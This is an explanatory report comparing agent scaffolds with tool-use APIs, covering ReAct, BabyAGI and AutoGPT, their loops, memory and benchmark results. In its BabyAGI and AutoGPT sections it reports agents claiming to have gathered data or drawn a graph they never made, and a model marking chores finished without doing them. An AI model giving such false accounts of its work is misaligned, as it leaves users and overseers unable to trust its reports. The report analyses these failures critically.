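# Agent scaffolds that choose their own tasks, compared with tool-use APIs

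## What a scaffold adds to a language model

Since about 2023, "AI agent" has meant a language model together with a program, called an agent scaffold, that runs the model many times to pursue an objective. The model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold assembles the model's input for each call, carries out the actions its output requests, stores the results and ends the run. BabyAGI and AutoGPT made such scaffolds widely known in 2023, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use the same general kind of scaffold. Companies that sell access to models also offer tool-use APIs, through which a developer describes functions to the model and receives its requests to call them. With a basic tool-use API, the developer writes the loop that calls the model and chooses the tasks. Designers disagree about how much of that choice to give the model, and their decisions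 affect how reliably an agent works and how well people can see and stop what it does.

A language model given only a request to compare three laptops under a set budget and save a short report answers at once, often fluently. But its prices date from its training text, and it saves no file. It may still write that it has saved the report, because it can generate that sentence like any other text. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, starts from this kind of failure, in which an agent reports a success that never happened, and argues that politely instructing the model is the weakest remedy. Ordinary code outside the model has to check whether the task was done.

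The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a program must store the conversation and resend all of it with each new question. The earlier answers need not come from Claude, since the developer can write them. A feature in beta testing lets the API store the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and the storage is still outside the model.

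A language model also needs a second program to act. When its output requests a web search, the search has not yet run. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that such a request is only a proposal, which the surrounding software must still validate and run before observing the result. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), which builds a small coding agent from scratch, adds another step. After the search returns, the scaffold's code also determines what enters the record that the model will receive next time. If that code keeps only the top of a shop's web page and the price is at the bottom, the model never receives the price.

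A scaffold fills these gaps with several parts. Memory is text or code that the scaffold stores outside the model and later adds to its input. Planning produces a written series of steps toward the objective, which the agent can revise as results come in. A tool call is the model's structured request that the scaffold run a named function, such as a web search, with given arguments. Self-critique is the model's written judgement of its plan or result. A stopping rule determines when the program ends the run. In the laptop case, memory holds the prices already found, and the model might notice in a critique that one machine costs too much, but only the tool calls access the shop's website or the disk.

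Researchers divide the scaffold into more parts than this, but they disagree on how many. Guo and colleagues count six. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, count eight, partly because they separate the sandbox, which limits the files, websites and processes the agent can reach, from permission rules, which determine which actions within those limits need a person's approval. Either can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent confined to one folder can still overwrite last month's laptop report in that folder.

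Macedo instead asks what a scaffold cannot do without, and identifies four things. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot perceive or change anything outside itself. Without some management of its input, results accumulate until the useful ones are lost among the rest. Without at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys, such as a limit or an automatic check, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. The last condition is the most contestable, because most people would still call a loop with tools and no checks an agent, even if a bad one.

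Many engineers now call the scaffold a *harness*. According to Gertler and colleagues, "agent scaffold" came into use for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as standing instructions and tool definitions, while "harness" increasingly means the whole layer around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) keeps the two words apart. Gertler and colleagues point out that this distinction does not hold in practice, because running agents reassemble their instructions and tool lists as they go. This report therefore treats the words as synonyms and uses "scaffold" for both. "Harness" is more confusing when it means a testing program. The "SWE-bench harness", for instance, runs coding agents on set problems and grades what they produce, but plays no part in the agents' own work.

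### Three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, give a definition compact enough to use for every design. A scaffold h is a set of three procedures, C, U and T, that runs a model m on a task x. It begins from a starting state s₀ and repeats three steps:

```
while T(sₜ) = 0:
    cₜ = C(sₜ)
    aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
    (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)
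```

The state sₜ is everything the system holds at step t: the history, files, the plan, the condition of the outside environment and the remaining budget of time or money. Procedure C builds the context cₜ from that state by choosing which instructions, tool descriptions and parts of the history to give the model. The model then produces an action aₜ, drawn from π, its probability distribution over possible responses to that context. Procedure U executes the action, collects the resulting observation oₜ, and updates the state to sₜ₊₁. Procedure T uses the state to determine whether to stop, and the loop repeats as long as T returns 0. Under this definition, an agent is the pair (m, h), so changing either m or h makes a different agent.

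The model receives only the context cₜ, not the state sₜ. After twenty web pages, the state may contain every price in full while the context contains only a summary of them. If the summary has dropped the budget figure, the model can recommend a laptop that costs too much even if its reasoning is sound. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from" and applies to both the model and the environment, so the same model in the same scaffold can take a different path through the same task on another run. A single successful trajectory, the full record of one run, is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

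In this scheme, memory and the plan are part of the state, and C determines how much of them the model sees. U handles tool calls, and T is the stopping rule. Self-critique has no procedure of its own. Either the model writes its critique as one of its actions, or U makes an extra call to a model while preparing the next turn, as it may also do to summarize old history. In both cases, a model makes the judgement. External feedback, such as a failed test, an error message or a person's reply, is a signal that the model did not write itself. The two kinds of correction differ considerably in value.

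### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a cycle that nearly every later design builds on, before the first popular agents appeared. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers but looks nothing up; in action-only systems, a model issues commands without writing any reasoning. ReAct puts both into one stream of output. The agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions available in an environment and L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An item from L, called a *thought*, changes nothing outside and returns no observation; the scaffold only adds it to the context for the next call.

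The model then repeats a cycle of thought, action, and observation. For the laptops, it might first write that it needs three candidates below the limit, then request a search. The scaffold runs the search and appends the results. In its next thought, the model writes that the second laptop on the list is too expensive, and its next action opens the page of another one. The cycle continues until the model issues an action that means "finished". The original question-answering tests used only three actions. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, another found the next sentence containing a given string, and the third submitted the answer.

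The results varied by task. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, where an instruction might ask for a nickel-finished nightstand under $140. ReAct bought a fully suitable product in 40% of cases, compared with 30% for the same prompting without thoughts and 60% for human experts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for plain chain-of-thought reasoning.

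A hand count of 200 HotpotQA trajectories explains some of that. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's in the sample. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for pure reasoning. They included a pattern peculiar to the loop, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Uninformative searches caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. A loop that can repeat indefinitely needs a stopping rule that does not depend on the model finishing. In a combined version of the method, Yao and colleagues stopped the loop after seven steps for HotpotQA and fell back on reasoning without search, having found that more steps did not help.

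*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's successes. It attributes the gains in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand. Neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts accounted for the gains, and even substituting synonyms in the examples disrupted performance. These results are a serious objection to the claim that written thoughts make a model plan better. They are a weaker objection to the loop as a program structure, because an agent that needs today's price has to act, read the result and act again, whatever it writes in between.

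The ReAct loop is still widely used. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open coding scaffolds and found that seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. Eleven of the 13 combine more than one basic pattern, for instance by adding a cycle that runs tests and sends failures back for repair. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same loop, written as an ordinary *while* statement, in OpenAI's Codex CLI, the open-source OpenCode and a much smaller research prototype named Ark. This does not prove that the loop is the best arrangement, and Rombaut deliberately did not measure performance.

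*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in a product, Codex. In one example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to everything sent so far and calls the model again. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Because each call repeats the entire history, the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A long run can also fill the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a process called compaction.

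### Who decides the next task

In ReAct, the model chooses the next action, but a person supplies the task. When an objective is split into several tasks, the model, the scaffold's code or the developer must determine which comes next. The developer writes the code, but the developer's choice and the code's choice happen at different times. A developer who programs "search, compare, save" chooses the tasks before the run begins. Code that takes the top item from a changing list selects during the run, by a fixed rule, from tasks that nobody wrote down in advance.

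Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a coarser distinction between workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the model, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. It recommends using the simplest approach that works. Workflows are predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents suit problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. Anthropic notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations, to keep control of agents.

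Rombaut calls what drives the loop "arguably the most fundamental architectural distinction" among the 13 scaffolds he read. In nine of them, the model selects the tools and directs the exploration. Agentless and AutoCodeRover fix the order of the phases in code and call the model within each phase, while Prometheus mixes the two approaches. Aider leaves navigation to the user, who picks the files, and gives the model no callable tools. If Aider edits the wrong file because the user selected it, the user is responsible for the mistake, whereas a model-driven agent has to find the right file itself and can fail to do so.

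The laptop objective makes the alternatives easy to compare because anyone can check whether the run produced three machines within the budget and a report on the disk. If a developer fixes the steps in advance, the program will not drift off the task, but there may be no step for finding a replacement when a laptop goes out of stock halfway through. If the model chooses the steps, it can look for a replacement, but it can also keep opening reviews until a step limit ends the run. BabyAGI combines the two approaches. Its code takes the next item from a task list, and the model rewrites the list after every result.

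## BabyAGI: a task list rewritten after every result

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, described the design behind BabyAGI in a Twitter post on 28 March 2023, calling it a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent". Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces the idea to people who were using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" to write business plans and marketing copy. Nakajima wanted to automate the whole process. A friend who saw the post suggested the name, a joke on "artificial general intelligence", and Nakajima then realised the program was better suited to tasks in general than to founding companies. Within days he put a pared-down script on GitHub, with 105 lines of code out of 140 lines in total.

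The script keeps a task list and makes three model calls in every round. One call carries out a task, one writes new tasks, and one puts the list in order:

```
repeat:
    task    = first item, removed from the list
    context = names of past tasks whose results lie nearest the objective
    result  = execute(objective, context, task)
    store result together with the task's name
    list    = list + create(objective, result, task, list)
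    list    = prioritise(objective, list)
```

Each of the three functions inserts its inputs into a fixed prompt, sends the prompt to the model and reads the reply.

| Function | What the model receives | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The objective, the current task, names of related past tasks | A result, as text |
| Task creation | The objective, the latest result, the task that produced it, the unfinished tasks | New tasks |
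| Prioritisation | The objective, all unfinished tasks, the number at which the list should start | The same tasks, renumbered in a new order |

The program always runs the first task on a list that the model has ordered. LangChain, a company whose open-source library links model calls together, published its own version of the program. The prioritisation prompt in the code of its *BabyAGI User Guide* includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks," but the program doesn't enforce it. The program replaces the old list with whatever the model returns, so any task the model leaves out is lost.

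### How the program finds past results

BabyAGI stores its results outside the model and searches them by meaning. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in LangChain's version), so that texts with similar meanings usually have vectors close together. The program computes a vector vᵢ for each result. To search, it computes a vector q for the query and measures its distance from every stored vector:

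d(q, vᵢ) = Σⱼ (qⱼ − vᵢⱼ)²

It then retrieves the five entries with the smallest distances. If all the vectors have length 1, the distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity. A result about "notebook prices" can match a query about "affordable laptops" even though the two share no words.

LangChain's code limits the value of this search in two ways. It always uses the objective as the query rather than the current task, so an agent about to write a laptop report gets the same five entries as one about to check a warranty, unless a newer result is closer to the objective. It also compares the objective with the stored results but passes only the task names to the model, so the prompt shows that the agent has finished "check the price of laptop B" but doesn't include the price.

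A fact can still reach later rounds through the wording of a new task. The task-creation call receives the latest result in full, so the model can copy a price or a product name from it. If the model doesn't copy the fact, it stays in the store and no later call receives it.

### Three rounds with the laptops

For the laptop objective, suppose that the list starts with one task, "Make a to-do list", and that the model adds three tasks in every round. A run might go like this:

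| Round | Task executed and its result | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list. The result names the main steps. | 2. Find three laptops under the budget<br>3. Compare their specifications<br>4. Save a short report |
| 2 | Find three laptops under the budget. The result names A, B and C. | 3. Check current prices of A, B and C<br>4. Read reviews of A, B and C<br>5. Compare their battery life<br>6. Compare their specifications<br>7. Save a short report |
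| 3 | Check current prices. The result puts B over the budget. | 4. Find a replacement for B<br>5. Look for B in other shops<br>6. Read reviews of A, B and C<br>7. Compare their battery life<br>8. Check the warranties of A and C<br>9. Compare their specifications<br>10. Save a short report |

The third round shows the design at its best, because the step of replacing a laptop comes directly from the price result. But the report, the only thing the user asked to keep, has moved from third to seventh on the task list.

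The arithmetic behind this is simple. Each round removes one task and adds k new ones, so a list that starts with L₀ tasks has this length after n rounds:

Lₙ = L₀ + n(k − 1)

With L₀ = 1 and k = 3, the lengths are 3, 5 and 7. If k is 1, the list stays the same length. It empties only if the model adds fewer than one task per round on average. At one new task every two rounds, a list of nine takes 18 rounds to empty.

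In the example run in LangChain's guide, whose objective was a weather report for San Francisco, the list grew from one task to five and then to nine, which fits the formula with k = 5. At that rate, 100 rounds would take 300 model calls and leave 401 tasks waiting. Because each prioritisation call copies out the whole list, those calls alone would rewrite 20,300 entries. OpenAI charged users for every call. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk of such programs.

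### Invented results and unfinished reports

The first version executed each task with another model call, which could not search the web or write files. LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks", and this happened in the weather run. When the task was to gather the expected temperature range, the model replied that it had gathered the data and gave a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. One round later it gave 60 to 70. It had made up both ranges, and no part of the program compared them. Meanwhile, "Analyze the data and create a weather report" moved from third to eighth on the task list, and the run ended after three rounds without a report.

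The run ended only because LangChain had set a limit of three. According to a comment in the code, the program "will keep on going forever" without a limit. It does so even if the list empties, because the Python loop keeps running with nothing to do. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the stopping procedure T always returns 0. The program prints the list, the next task and the result in each round, so a person watching can notice the drift and kill the process, but the program never waits for approval.

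A search tool fixes some of this. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the guide to the JavaScript version, replaces the execution call with a ReAct-style agent that can search the web, and shows ten rounds on the objective "Write a short weather report for SF today". The first result described sunny weather, 70 degrees, with light winds and low humidity. This was already a short weather report, though it may not have been accurate. Since no step compares results with the objective, the program continued for nine more rounds, researching the past month's wind and filling its list with plans to compare forecasts with averages.

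Only some of the new results came from web pages. When the task was to create a graph, the model had no drawing tool and returned a sentence describing one. In the next round it wrote that the forecast "can be seen in the graph created". The agent also researched the past month's average wind speed twice, getting 3.2 metres per second in round five and 2.7 in round ten. A finished task could come back because the task-creation prompt tells the model to avoid overlap with *incomplete* tasks and does not list the completed ones.

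The task list in this run grew and then shrank, with lengths of 1, 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 6. Several of the longer lists break off in the middle of their last task, as text does when a model reaches its output limit. A prioritisation call that reaches this limit deletes every task it has not yet copied, which probably explains at least part of the shrinkage. A user who saw only the lengths could easily mistake the deleted tasks for finished ones and think the agent was getting closer to its objective.

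### Does a written list keep the objective in view?

LangChain nevertheless saw an advantage in the list. In *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, its 2023 comparison of the new projects, LangChain reported that its usual agents sometimes forgot the objective after a few steps. ReAct agents and AutoGPT choose only their next action, whereas BabyAGI writes out a whole sequence of tasks, executes the first and then revises the rest. LangChain suspected that the list therefore tracks the state of the work, which should help on tasks with many steps. It called the observation anecdotal and gave no measurements.

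BabyAGI's code also copies the objective, word for word, into all three prompts in every round. An agent with no list could have the same reminder, so a BabyAGI run that stays on course does not show that the list kept it there. The weather runs show that the reminder is not enough either, since the objective was in the model's prompt each time it added another comparison with last month. A list can add a record of the work still to do. "Save a short report" can stay on the list through twenty detours, provided that the model keeps copying it.

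In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) tried to measure what planning contributes by building an agent in separable layers. They tested it on a version of Battleship in which the agent has 40 shots and 15 questions to find the 14 ship squares on a 64-square board. Its observations are noisy, with an error setting of 0.1. Each version of the agent played 18 boards three times, for a total of 54 games.

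The simplest version tracks beliefs with ordinary code, which keeps 500 guesses about where the ships are, updates them after each observation and fires at the most probable square. The second adds planning. The code simulates each possible shot or question one step ahead, estimates how much the outcome would narrow down the guesses, and picks an action on that basis. It saves some questions for early in the game and some for the end. The third adds reflection, also without a language model. If the agent's predictions have been poor for at least two turns and a change does better in simulation, the code switches to one of several preset tactics. In the fourth, a small language model may write that change instead.

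| Version | Turns with a model call | Games won, of 54 | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking only | 0% | 27 (50.0%) | 0 |
| Planning added | 0% | 40 (74.1%) | 11.9 |
| Reflection layer installed, switched off | 0% | 31 (57.4%) | 8.0 |
| Reflection switched on | 0% | 30 (55.6%) | 8.0 |
| Model-backed revision | 4.3% | 29 (53.7%) | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, no layers | 100% | 16 (29.6%) | 12.4 |
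| GPT-5-mini, no layers | 100% | 42 (77.8%) | 14.2 |

Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without any model calls. Jung and Son say the 95% confidence intervals of the first two versions don't overlap, but they do slightly, since one runs up to 62.9% and the other starts at 61.1%. The difference is still unlikely to be chance. A standard test of 27 wins against 40 gives a p-value of about 0.01, though it treats the 54 games as independent when they come from only 18 boards.

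It is harder to say which part of the planning layer helped, because the belief-only version asked no questions, while the planning version asked about 12 per game. Jung and Son respond that the questions are part of planning, since the simulation selects and times them. That description is fair, but they did not test a version that asks questions at arbitrary moments, or one that looks ahead and only shoots, so the gain can be attributed only to the planning layer as a whole.

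With reflection switched on, the agent won one fewer of its 54 games, a difference too small to show that reflection helped or hurt. The effect varied widely between boards. On one board reflection raised the F1 score, which measures how accurately the agent targets ships, by 0.140, and on another it lowered it by 0.148. Jung and Son found that reflection helped when the agent was confused for several turns and hurt when a brief dip in confidence would have passed without a change of tactics. The larger fall, from 40 wins to 31, occurred when the reflection layer was installed but reflection was switched off. Installing the layer had also changed the rules for asking questions, so the fall can't be attributed to reflection itself. Revision by a language model did best in a smaller run of 18 games, with a win rate of 61.1%, but over 54 games it won the fewest of the versions with a reflection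 layer.

This is decent evidence that a scaffold can improve an agent by comparing the likely consequences of its actions before it picks one, but it is only weak support for BabyAGI. The Battleship planner is code that applies exact rules, looks one step ahead and never writes a list, whereas BabyAGI's planner is a language model that writes several steps in ordinary prose, with no simulation to show when a step is useless. The experiment also doesn't test LangChain's idea of planning as state tracking, because every layered version tracked state through belief tracking, which Jung and Son never removed. A planner-executor comparison on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, is closer to BabyAGI's situation.

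In the bottom two rows of the table, GPT-5-mini had no belief tracker or planning code and won about as often as the planning version. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, won far less often. How much an agent gains from outside planning thus depends on how well its model already plans, and a task list that helped a 2023 model might add little to a stronger one.

### From task lists to functions

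Nakajima later changed the parts that had caused the most trouble. According to Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, he made seven more versions of BabyAGI, each named after a different animal. One of them, BabyCatAGI, has about 300 lines. E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, lists the differences in its directory entry for BabyCatAGI. The model creates tasks only once, at the start. The program then works through them with a search tool and combines the results into a report. Each task also records which earlier tasks it depends on, so the program can fetch their results directly instead of searching by similarity.

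In the growth formula, k is zero after the first round, so a list of eight tasks ends after eight more rounds. This is less flexible, because no later call can add a task such as finding a replacement for laptop B.

The original project is now archived in a separate repository as a snapshot from September 2024. The README of *BabyAGI* credits it with introducing task planning as a method for building autonomous agents. The main repository contains a different program, which IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* calls BabyAGI 2. Nakajima had concluded that the best way to build a general agent was to build "the simplest thing that can build itself".

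This program keeps a database of reusable pieces of code, called functions, instead of a task list. The package documentation for *BabyAGI* gives the example of a request to fetch the day's score from the sports site ESPN and email it to someone. The agent first checks whether an existing function will do. If none will, it breaks the job into small reusable components, writes the missing ones and combines them into a final function. The new code stays in the database for later requests. This removes one weakness of the original, in which a completed task left behind only text, which was often invented. A function either runs or produces an error, and the program logs its inputs, outputs and errors, although a function that runs without error can still fetch the wrong score.

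A second experimental agent in the package goes further in choosing its own work. A user describes a kind of person, such as a salesperson at a software company, and the model invents tasks that this person might request. The agent then writes functions for those tasks. The user sets the number of tasks, three in the example, which gives the process a limit that the first BabyAGI lacked. Other parts of the package can still run without a limit, because one function can trigger another automatically, and the documentation warns of unintended recursion. Nakajima labels the self-building features experimental, and the README rules out production use.

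The most recent version, babyagi3, resembles a personal assistant. The main description is Ravi's *babyagi3*, a page by a company that sells email addresses and phone numbers for agents and so has an interest in making the program sound capable. Ravi describes the whole system as a single loop in which every input is a message and the model chooses an action in response. The agent can write new tools during a session and keep them after a restart. Its scheduler can start a task at a set time without a new message from the user.

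## AutoGPT: one command at a time, with written self-criticism

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, built AutoGPT to pursue long-term goals without constant human help. Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* dates its release to 30 March 2023, two days after Nakajima described BabyAGI on Twitter. According to the *Introduction* in AutoGPT's documentation, the idea is to "let an LLM [large language model] decide what to do over and over" while adding the results of its actions to the prompt. AutoGPT could search the web, write files and run programs, whereas the first BabyAGI could only produce text.

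A user starts by typing a name and role for the agent and up to five goals. A user who types nothing gets Entrepreneur-GPT, whose role is to run businesses and increase the user's net worth. For the laptops, the user might name the agent Laptop-GPT and tell it to find three machines under $900, compare them and save a short report. *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes a version that needs only one sentence from the user. When asked for a vegan chocolate recipe, GPT-4 named the agent RecipeGPT and wrote its goals.

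### What the prompt contains

The program places the goals inside a long, mostly fixed prompt. The developer stevenic, in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, published one copy and spent a night running it through GPT-4 by hand. *AutoGPT's Prompt* reproduces another, from 18 April 2023. The two copies have the same parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Opening | The name, the role and an instruction to make decisions without seeking the user's help |
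| Goals | Whatever the user entered |
| Constraints | Short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so save important information to files at once; no user assistance; use only the listed commands |
| Commands | 19 or 20 actions with their arguments, including a web search, writing a file, running a Python program, starting a sub-agent and ending the run |
| Resources | Internet access, long-term memory, sub-agents that use the cheaper GPT-3.5, file output |
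| Performance evaluation | Review actions continuously, self-criticise constantly, reflect on past decisions, finish in few steps because every command has a cost |
| Response format | A template for the reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read |

The command lists are nearly the same, but one includes posting a tweet and the other includes running shell commands, which can do almost anything on the user's computer. Neither list has a command for asking the user a question, so if the user hasn't said whether the budget includes tax, the model has to guess. Later, stevenic wrote a simpler prompt with an *ask* command.

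### One reply and the next prompt

For the laptop objective, the model's first reply might look like this:

```
{
    "thoughts": {
        "text": "I need current prices for laptops under $900.",
        "reasoning": "Prices in my training data may be out of date.",
        "plan": "- search for laptops under $900\n- choose three and check their prices\n- compare their specifications\n- save a short report",
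        "criticism": "I should not rely on a single shop for prices.",
        "speak": "I will search the web for laptops under $900."
    },
    "command": {
        "name": "google",
        "args": {"input": "best laptops under $900"}
    }
}
```

The program prints the thoughts on the screen, but it acts only on the command. It runs the search and adds the result to the message history after the words "Command google returned:". It also saves the reply and the result together in a memory store, which it searches by embedding, as BabyAGI does.

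The next prompt begins with the same instructions and goals, followed by the date and any entries from the memory store that resemble the current situation. Recent messages come next, and the program leaves out the oldest ones if they don't all fit within its length limit. The prompt ends with a request for the next command. According to stevenic, the prompt often included the latest reply twice, because the history and the memory store both contain it.

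BabyAGI's code takes the first item from a stored task list. AutoGPT has no such list. Its plan is a text field that the model writes afresh in every reply and that no code reads. AutoGPT therefore needs one model call per round instead of BabyAGI's three, and it can respond at once to a surprise, such as laptop B selling out. However, a step such as "save a short report" stays in the plan only as long as the model keeps copying it from earlier replies.

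In stevenic's trial, the copying worked. The goal was to write a short story about flowers, and the first plan had seven steps, beginning with researching what flowers mean. Later plans dropped the research once it was done and kept the remaining steps almost word for word. The plan also included two tasks the model had chosen itself, creating a cover image and tweeting the story, probably because commands for both were on its list.

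### The WebShop and ALFWorld tests

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested the AutoGPT loop with several models on the first 50 instructions in WebShop, the simulated store, and 134 games in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. The agent received each task as its goal and each permitted action as a tool, with one to three examples of how to use the tools. It did badly without examples. A WebShop purchase counted as a success only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all matched the instruction.

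For comparison, Yang and colleagues used a smaller model for each environment that had learned by imitating demonstrations of the task. In a second set of runs, they added this model's suggested next action to AutoGPT's prompt and asked the language model to use its own judgement. The table gives success rates:

| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, one suggestion | WebShop, five suggestions | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, one suggestion |
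|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 22.7% | – | – | 30.6% | – |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 32% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 24% | 22% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 23% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | – | – | 0% | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AutoGPT with GPT-4 outperforms the imitation models. The ALFWorld result supports this conclusion. GPT-4 won 65 games and the imitation model won 41, even though GPT-4 had at most 35 steps per game and the imitation model had 50. On WebShop, the two differed by less than one task in 50, which is no evidence that either is better. However, AutoGPT had only 20 steps there, while the imitation model had 100.

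The choice of model mattered far more than the factors in these comparisons. In the same scaffold, GPT-3.5 won only 10 ALFWorld games. Its completion rate was 86.6%, so it apparently marked most games as finished without completing the chore. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on WebShop because it couldn't produce replies in the required format.

Yang and colleagues did not run GPT-4 in a simpler loop, so their study cannot show how much AutoGPT's design contributed. ReAct had scored higher with the older PaLM-540B, at 40% on WebShop and 71% on ALFWorld. The comparison is loose because ReAct's prompts contained worked examples of whole tasks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the lack of such examples hurt Claude and GPT-3.5. Still, the scores are not evidence that a written plan and criticism improve on the basic loop. GAIA later allowed a closer comparison between AutoGPT and GPT-4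 with tools.

### Why a second model's suggestions helped

GPT-4 with suggestions did better on WebShop than either GPT-4 or the imitation model alone. Yang and colleagues propose that outside opinions help GPT-4 overcome its own biases, though they say the mechanism remains unclear. A simpler explanation, based on their other figures, is that the suggestions led GPT-4 to complete more purchases. Alone, it bought something in 68% of tasks, and 35.3% of its purchases were correct. With five suggestions, those figures rose to 86% and 37.2%. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from completing more purchases, and the rest from choosing better products.

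The pattern reversed for GPT-3.5. It bought slightly less often with five suggestions, but the share of correct purchases rose from 14% to 27.9%. The imitation model had learned from demonstrations of the task and could use product images, which the language models could not see. Its suggestions therefore carried information missing from AutoGPT's prompt.

Random suggestions had the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues tried them only with GPT-3.5 on WebShop, where success fell from 12% to 6%, or from six tasks to three. That drop could be chance, but the purchase rate also fell from 86% to 44%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Even bad suggestions take up room in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 was poor at ignoring them.

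The same weakness appeared in ALFWorld with a real adviser. The imitation model often got stuck, repeating an instruction such as "go to shelf 12" dozens of times. GPT-4 rejected 85.4% of its suggestions and won 69 games instead of 65. GPT-3.5 rejected 76.9% but sometimes got stuck in the same loop by following the adviser, and its wins fell from 10 to 4. A second opinion helps only if it contains useful information and the model can tell when to ignore it.

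### Loops, lost steps, invented facts and cost

Users soon found that AutoGPT also got stuck in loops, attempting the same subtask repeatedly. The way the program builds its prompt makes such loops likely. Once the record of a failed search drops out of the recent messages, the agent depends on the memory store to retrieve it. If the store returns something else, the prompt looks much as it did before the search, and the model will probably request the same search again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window for AutoGPT's tendency to "go off the rails".

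Steps disappear in the same way. The prompt includes an instruction to save important information to files immediately, but the program doesn't check that the model has done so. If the model doesn't save a price, that price may be gone by the time the model writes the report. Most of the available memory stores also start each run empty, so with those stores a second attempt at the laptop task can't use memories from the first.

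Invented facts persist for a different reason, which is that AutoGPT saves everything the model writes in its thoughts to the history and the memory store. If the model writes that laptop B costs $849 before any shop's page has shown a price, later prompts will contain that figure near the real ones. The only sign that the figure is unsupported will be that it appears in a reply rather than in a command's result.

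A command's result may itself be another model's guess. The *evaluate_code* command has a model assess code without running it. In the flower trial, the main model used this command to pick the best-rated story idea from a list. stevenic pointed out that the main model could have chosen the idea itself, without the extra call. He also removed the sub-agents, because they made no decision that the main model couldn't have made. He says this cut model calls roughly in half.

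OpenAI then charged at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) of GPT-4 input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A call with 4,000 tokens of input and 300 of output cost about 14 cents, so a run of 50 commands cost about $7, whether or not it produced a report. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described the program in its README as "quite expensive to run" and advised users to set spending limits with OpenAI. It also said the program probably would not do well in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

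### Criticism without new evidence

The criticism field looks like a safeguard against these failures. But the model writes it in the same reply as the plan, from the same context, and no command runs in between. Let W be a fact about the world, such as whether laptop B really costs less than $900. Let c be the context and r the whole reply, including its criticism. The model draws r from π(· | c), its distribution over replies, which already reflects everything it learned in training. For an ideal reasoner who knew both c and π, the reply would therefore leave the probability of W unchanged:

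P(W | c, r) = P(W | c)

The criticism can still be useful. Models don't draw every conclusion that their context supports, and writing more can help them draw one they missed. If the context contains a price of $949 and a budget of $900, the model may identify the conflict in its criticism. Because the command comes last in the reply, the model can then choose a different one. The criticism may also lead to a command that checks a second shop, and the result of that command is new evidence. But if the context contains only an invented price of $849, criticism alone cannot correct it.

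Yang and colleagues reproduce two replies that show both sides of this. One task asked for a folding storage ottoman measuring 60 × 40 × 40 cm. Following a suggestion, GPT-4 clicked on an item, wrote that it matched the required size, and gave "N/A" as its criticism. The search results cut off the item's title, but the visible part gave the size as "40x40x". The right size may have been available on the product's page, which the model had not yet opened.

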